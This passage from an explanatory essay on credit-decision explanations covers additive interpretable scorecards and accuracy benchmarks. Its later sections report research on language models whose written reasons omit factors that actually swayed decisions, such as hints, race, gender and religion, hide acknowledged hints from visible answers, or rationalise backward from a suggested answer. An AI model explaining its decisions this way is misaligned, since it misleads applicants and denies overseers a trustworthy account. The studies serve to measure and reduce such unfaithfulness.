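| Additive fit to the log-odds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Whole-number scorecard | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint factor | 4 for the combination | (included) | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |

With the joint factor, nobody has to decide how to divide the 4 points. The applicant's score is 3.5 above the cut-off, so she can also see that losing the combination would get her approved, but clearing either of the other marks would not. Finding the pair is difficult, however. Software can search for pairs that improve the predictions, but each one it adds makes the model harder to read, and an interaction among five factors may have no sensible name.

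### The two-layer additive risk model

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants were to build a black box for home-equity credit data and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model and won an award for it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes this model, which sorts 23 factors into ten groups called subscales, such as delinquency and the age of accounts. Each subscale k produces its own probability of default, and a second layer combines the ten:

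r_k = σ(b_k + Σ f_p(x_p)), summed over the factors in subscale k

r = σ(b + Σ α_k r_k), summed over the subscales

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. The curves f_p are step functions. For an external risk estimate on which low values are bad, the model starts at −1.094 points and adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if below 71 and another 0.782 if below 64. Someone with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799. The developers keep the curves monotone by allowing no negative additions, so a higher estimate never raises the predicted risk.

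Each subscale's contribution to the final log-odds is exact because the second layer is additive, but a single factor's contribution isn't, because σ is nonlinear within each subscale. A factor worth 2 points raises the subscale's probability from 2 to 12 percent if the other factors add up to −4, but from 12 to 50 percent if they add up to −2. The problem of dividing a joint effect therefore arises again, though only among the one to four factors in a group.

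The reasons drawn from a readable model can still be poorly chosen, as the paper's example of a notice shows. For an applicant with a 95.2 percent risk, the procedure selects two conditions from each of the two largest subscales. Two of the four reasons are that the average account age is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. The second follows from the first, so the applicant gets only three separate facts. The procedure would also leave out a serious problem in a third subscale.

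The model gave up no measurable accuracy. These are averages over ten rounds of testing:

| Model | Factors | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive | Binned | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive | Binned | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | Binned | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Binned | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | Binned | 73.1% | 0.800 |
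| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | Original | 69.9% | 0.771 |

The two-layer model correctly classified 6 more applicants per 1,000 than XGBoost did with the same bins, but results varied much more than that between rounds. The bins mattered more than the choice of model. The single-layer version did almost as well, so the subscales mainly make the model easier to read.

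### Rudin's proposal and the many good models

Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems more workable because regulators would not have to decide how small a difference counts as equal. It would also produce the evidence needed for a stricter rule.

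She also argues that readable models can become more accurate, because people can spot faults in them and fix the data. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance more.

Her general argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one. This set may be large and varied, because a finite number of records can't single out one best model. If it is, simpler models can probably approximate some of its members closely, so at least one simple model is probably accurate too. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon sets, relative to all the models under consideration, because of how practitioners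 train models. Their result is a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in lending, where defaults are noisy because they depend partly on events after the application, such as losing a job.

According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), a practical sign of a large set is that many different methods perform about equally well. The FICO results fit this pattern. The paper recommends trying several standard methods first, because fitting them is easier than searching for an interpretable model.

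Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that Rudin doesn't show that the Rashomon set is usually large or that a large set must contain a simple model. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may take more time and expertise than the developer has. They add that a fair comparison would allow the same effort for explaining a black box. Rudin argues, however, that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. The set also depends on the best model available, so a simple model may fall outside the margin when a new method raises the best accuracy.

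### What simplicity costs

New methods have recently raised it. A tabular foundation model is a network pre-trained on a huge number of tables, most of them synthetic. The lender gives it past customers' records along with the new applicant's, and it makes a prediction without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 credit-default datasets, and the foundation model TabPFN-3 performed best.

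AUC has a direct meaning here. If we pair a random defaulter with a random customer who repaid, it is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. TabPFN-3 would order 764 of 1,000 such pairs correctly, and logistic regression 715. The benchmark's average error rates also allow a rough translation into decisions for 1,000 applicants, of whom 220 would default:

| Model | AUC | Defaulters refused, out of 220 | Good customers refused, out of 780 |
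|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 148 | 227 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 144 | 238 |
| T2G-Former (neural network) | 0.749 | 145 | 242 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 143 | 286 |

Logistic regression catches nearly as many defaulters as CatBoost but rejects 48 more people who would have repaid. The researchers chose each model's cut-off to balance caught defaulters against false alarms, and a real lender's cut-offs would differ. Even so, the extra rejections seriously harm the applicants whom better reasons are supposed to help.

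It is less clear how much of the gap comes from simplicity. The logistic regression in this benchmark used a straight line for each numeric factor, and the benchmark included no additive model with curves or steps. On the FICO data, binning alone raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030, close to the average gap of 0.035 between logistic regression and CatBoost. But binning doesn't always close the gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports a gap of 0.056 on Taiwanese credit card data between XGBoost and a logistic scorecard whose method includes bins. Some of that gap may come from interactions that no additive model can represent.

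The performance lost by using a simple model also depends on how much data the lender has. With 750 records, logistic regression was 0.004 behind CatBoost, while TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.023. With 30,000 records, TabPFN-3's lead shrank to 0.009. When Baesens and colleagues reduced defaults to one in 400, logistic regression overtook CatBoost. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression's average prediction was almost exactly right. A lender would need to correct TabPFN-3's underestimate before using a fixed probability as its cut-off.

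Monotonicity is a milder restriction and reduces predictive performance less. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without it on five public data sets. It usually lowered AUC by less than 0.2 percent on large data sets, and by 2 to 3 percent on smaller ones with many constrained factors. Monotonic trees can still contain interactions, so the reasons for a decision can't simply be read off the model. But monotonicity makes a counterfactual more informative, as the fifth section showed. A large lender has little excuse for leaving it out where the direction of a factor's effect is well established.

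### What exact contributions leave open

An additive model with Nubank's 291 conventional factors would have 291 curves, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. Crook and colleagues make the same point about decision trees, which become unreadable when they grow large enough. An auditor could still check the curves one at a time, because the meaning of each doesn't depend on the rest. The applicant doesn't need them all, since the lender can sort her 291 contributions and print the largest. But four reasons may not be enough, even if their contributions are exact. A purely additive model could have refused the applicant in the fourth section, whose sixty minor facts each added 0.1, and any four of those facts would explain little of her score.

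The contributions still depend on the reference applicant, but additivity makes the effect of that choice easy to follow. Changing the reference applicant's value for one factor shifts that factor's contribution by the same amount for every applicant and doesn't affect the other contributions. With the network, by contrast, giving the reference applicant a short history doubled the score for high utilization. Anyone who has the curves can redo the comparison, but the lender still chooses which comparison determines the notice.

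Simplicity helps even less with correlated factors. If a delinquency and a collections flag always occur together, equally good additive models can assign the points to either one, as in the sixth section, and each model's stated reasons will still be exact. A penalty on the number of factors keeps a model from splitting the points between the two but doesn't determine which one gets them. If many good models exist, as Rudin argues, so do many sets of exact reasons. She sees this as an opportunity for experts to choose a model that makes sense to them. In an additive model the choice is at least visible, so people can ask the lender to defend it.

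### Raw transactions

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful factors. A customer's payment history doesn't arrive in that form. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, most lenders compress it into hand-made factors and often drop the text describing each payment. Nubank's transformer avoids this step, and its gain over boosted trees, reported in the first section, came without any new source of data. At an AUC of 0.75, that gain would mean about 9 more correctly ordered pairs in 1,000. Other companies are building similar models. Visa has one trained on six billion card transactions, described in *CADENCE* (2026), and Revolut has a family of models trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers. Size doesn't help with every task, since Revolut's models barely improved at predicting repeat subscription payments when made a hundred times larger.

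In reply to claims about hidden patterns, Rudin argues that an interpretable model might use the same patterns once someone has found them. Some patterns the Nubank team mentions, such as payment behavior before due dates, could become named factors. Crook and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because useful features may be too numerous or too hard to express. The Nubank result supports their doubt so far, since 291 hand-made factors were not enough to match the transformer. But the comparison did not include new factors designed from what the transformer had learned, so it doesn't settle the matter.

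Some lenders may prefer a compromise, such as the hybrid from Kanziga and colleagues, which adds a correction from boosted trees to a logistic scorecard. This hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. Kanziga and colleagues score each prediction's readability by dividing the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. They call a prediction fully interpretable if it scores 0.9 or more, and driven by machine learning if it scores below 0.7.

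Only 6.3 percent of the Taiwanese cases were fully interpretable, but 69.5 percent of those customers defaulted, so they are the kind of applicant who would receive a notice. This pattern partly follows from how the measure is defined, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge. A scorecard probability of 80 percent with a correction of 8 points counts as fully interpretable, while 5 percent with a correction of 3 points counts as driven by machine learning, although the first correction is larger. In East African data about who has a bank account, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to fall into the machine-learning group. Lower predicted rates of account ownership may explain part of that difference. The lender still needs Shapley values to explain the correction for anyone in the machine-learning group.

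## Reasons written by language models

A lender can use a language model to explain a refusal in two ways. The language model can put another model's factor scores into prose, or it can read the application, make the decision itself and then explain it. The lender can check the prose against the scores in the first case, but there are no such scores in the second, so anyone who doubts the explanation has to run experiments.

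### Putting factor scores into prose

Few applicants can interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, so some developers have a language model turn the values into a letter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this on four data sets, including the German credit data. For each data set, they trained a model made of many decision trees, leaving out protected characteristics such as sex and age. They then picked 100 people the model had rejected and computed their SHAP values with TreeSHAP.

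Five language models wrote the explanations. Each prompt contained the person's data, typical values among accepted people, the predicted probability, the cut-off and the three factors with the largest scores in either direction. Another language model extracted the claims from each text for comparison with the prompt. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The results for German credit were:

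| Language model | Factor values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The errors in direction are the most serious. In 86 percent of them, across all four data sets, the text gave a fact that had counted in the person's favor as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood" because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, as did a credit history labeled "critical". GPT-4o mini got the direction of such values wrong every time. A language model is therefore least reliable when a credit model's scoring contradicts common sense, which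 is also when the applicant most needs an accurate explanation.

The prompts were part of the problem. In a third of the cases about students, all three listed factors had counted in the student's favor, so the list contained no true reason for the decision. Two of the language models then presented strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Such cases may be rarer in real lending, because the researchers set low cut-offs to get enough refusals (the credit model turned down 134 of 200 test applicants). A lender can avoid the problem by giving the language model only the factors that counted against the applicant.

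Even a letter that describes the scores perfectly will leave out what the scores leave out, such as the interaction in the four-factor case.

### Errors that affect some groups more than others

Van den Bulck and colleagues also looked for differences between social groups. They generated each explanation with the person's protected characteristics in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped. If groups still differ when the characteristics are left out, the difference must come from the other facts in the prompt. Swapping one characteristic and nothing else shows whether that characteristic changes the text.

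The differences in accuracy between men and women came mostly from facts other than the applicants' sex. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the most important factor in a credit refusal, whatever its score. The checking account was the top factor for 57 percent of the men but only 38 percent of the women. As a result, the explanations identified the top factor correctly for 90 percent of men and 65 percent of women. Removing applicants' sex from the prompt doesn't fix this kind of error.

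Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy, but race and gender labels did affect what they wrote. In law school rejections, Claude told 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabeled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10 percent. The statement was true, but it took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the factors outside the top three, compared with 28 percent when the prompt left out race. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about remedial classes, and relabeling girls as boys made their letters less positive too.

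The only setup without a significant difference between groups used the two most accurate language models and left protected characteristics out of the prompts. With 100 people per data set, the test could have missed smaller differences. A lender can easily adopt both measures, and it can also run the extraction check on every letter before sending it.

A letter can also be accurate but leave out a reason the applicant needs, as the eighth section explained. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested 20 language models on explaining denials made under fixed rules. Gemma 4 12B, for example, told a family denied public housing that it had too many assets, but not that owning a suitable home also disqualified it. When a denial had several causes, knowing that an explanation gave a true reason was no better than chance for predicting whether changing the facts it cited could reverse the denial. Current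 models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better than small open ones, citing enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92 to 99 percent of these denials. Most of the models that reason before answering still fell below 80 percent when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule behind the denial helped all the open models that had room to improve.

### When the language model makes the decision

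A language model writes one token at a time, processing all the text so far to calculate what should come next. If a lender asks the model for a decision and then for the reason, it produces the decision in one round of this calculation and the explanation in later rounds. The later rounds can use internal results from the earlier text, so some information about the decision may carry over, but nothing in the procedure copies out the steps that led to the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because the network generates them without access to information about how it made its prediction.

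Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the decision because the network reads it when it produces the answer. The text can still omit something that influenced both the reasoning and the answer.

Researchers can test for such omissions by changing one fact and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models without appearing in their written reasoning, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026).

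*Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a measure. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the older candidate in 26 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations often cited age and skills but never gender. For each fact c in a question, the measure compares two numbers:

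- effect(c) = how much the model's answers change when c changes
- mention(c) = how often the explanations give c as a reason

The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and mention rate across all the facts. In the nursing example, gender has an effect of 44 percentage points but a mention rate of zero, which lowers the correlation.

### Hints, hiring and loans

Another common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user likes one of the answers. Researchers select the questions where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, then count how often the explanation gives the hint as a reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models. According to a summary by Luo and colleagues, even the most advanced models often followed hints without acknowledging them.

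Luo and colleagues found the same in two small models from 2026. Qwen3.5-9B gave the hint as a reason in 22.5 percent of such cases and Gemma 4 12B in 12 percent. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion made this worse, and their explanations then almost never mentioned a hint that still changed the answer.

The reader may also see only part of what the model wrote. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning almost 88 percent of the time, but in their visible answers only about a third of the time. A lender that reads only the visible answer will miss most of these influences, even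 though the model has usually written them down.

Hints are artificial, but similar omissions occur in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models resumes that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. Instructions against discrimination worked well in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. Wherever the gaps were significant, the researchers searched the models' justifications and found no mention of race or gender. They also checked 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender changed, and again found no mention of either.

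Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned factors and applied it to loans. A language model reads a few applications and suggests facts that might matter. The software then creates two versions of up to 2,500 synthetic applications, one with the fact emphasized and one with it removed or reversed. It flags the fact if significantly more decisions flip one way than the other, and if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases. Among seven models, it found these unmentioned influences on loan decisions:

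| Applicants approved more often | Models affected | Size of the effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| People with good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| People who write formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |

In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Both explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio, but it was described as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A single pair could differ by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, but across 2,500 pairs this model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

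The ratio may well have mattered to both decisions, so the explanations could be true. But if religion changed the decision, the refusal letter omits a principal reason, and an unlawful one. The applicant could spend months paying down debt without suspecting that religion played a part.

These results have limits. The software tests only the facts that the language model suggests, and changing one fact in a text can accidentally change others. The software also counts any discussion of a factor's role as a mention, even a denial that the factor mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models, but in loan cases it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics did affect a decision, that statement is false, which is worse than not mentioning them.

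### What has improved

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favorable conclusion about 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested whether one model's explanation helps other models predict the first model's answer to a similar case. Explanations provided 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy. For example, raising accuracy from 80 to 85 percent would be 25 percent of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, including stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, so the case against introspection is less complete than the argument about separate outputs implies.

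The worst failures, in which an explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, are less common in larger models. Mayne and colleagues found them in 13 to 15 percent of cases for the smallest models and 6 to 9 percent for the commercial ones. Beyond a modest level of ability, however, larger models did not give clearly better explanations.

These findings are compatible with the hidden influences on loan decisions. A factor that changes 3 decisions in 100 has little effect on how well people can predict a model's decisions, so explanations that omit it can still be useful on average. But for the applicants whose outcomes it changed, those explanations leave out the deciding factor.

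Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the decision to fit the explanation. A second language model deletes from the question the facts that the explanation did not cite, and the first model then answers the shortened question from scratch. On the questions with hints, this raised the correlation between effects and mentions from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The lender in the previous section similarly made a false notice true by using an additive model that made different decisions. The remedy could remove religion from a loan application, but it could also remove income if the explanation did not cite it. It also keeps any proxies that the explanation does cite. Karvonen and Marks found that a college affiliation was enough to produce racial gaps on resumes without names.

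An explanation can also cite something that played no part in the decision. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small models that said they rejected a quiz option because its profile lacked some fact. In a pilot, the profile did contain the fact in about 32 percent of the specific objections. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. This clearly changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile in only one of three larger runs. A lender could test a reason such as "no proof of income" the same way, by adding the proof and running the application several more times.

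### Tracing the calculation

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation with the calculation inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is roughly 92. Another part determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these results gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

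Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that improved its answers. Loan decisions may have the same problem. There is plenty of text about why lenders refuse people, so a language model can easily produce a conventional reason, whatever led to its decision.

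Reasoning written before the answer can mislead in the same way. The researchers asked the model for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own, and suggested that the answer was 4. The trace showed that the model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to match.

To produce a trace, the researchers train a substitute network that approximates the original using 30 million internal patterns. Many of these patterns have a recognizable meaning, such as "ends in 5". The researchers map how the active patterns influence one another, discard the weaker links and group similar patterns by hand. They test the result by changing patterns in the original network. For example, a pattern for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation. When the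 researchers replace it with the pattern for adding 9 and 9, the model predicts 1998 instead.

Such a trace can reveal how the model reached its answer, which factor scores leave out. With 0 + 0 as the reference, Baseline Shapley gives the two numbers scores of 36 and 59 whether the model carries the 1 or uses the parallel routes. The scores depend only on inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. Rudin's objection, that an explanation can match a model's outputs but not its calculations, rests on this kind of difference.

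Changing a model's internal activity can also reveal and reduce an influence that its written reasons omit. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activity over texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction representing race. While the model assessed resumes, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. In four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. The reduction was evidence that race had affected the decisions, though the written justifications gave no sign of it.

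Tracing can't yet supply the reasons for a credit notice. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured a small fraction of the network's mechanisms. The substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the method doesn't show how the network selects which earlier words to use. The researchers further simplified the published diagrams by hand, so a trace is itself an incomplete explanation that needs testing.

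Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work. That is a reason to look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes about itself, but it isn't evidence of how often loan officers misreport their reasons. Anthropic also reports that a person needs a few hours to understand a trace, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application with its credit file is usually much longer.
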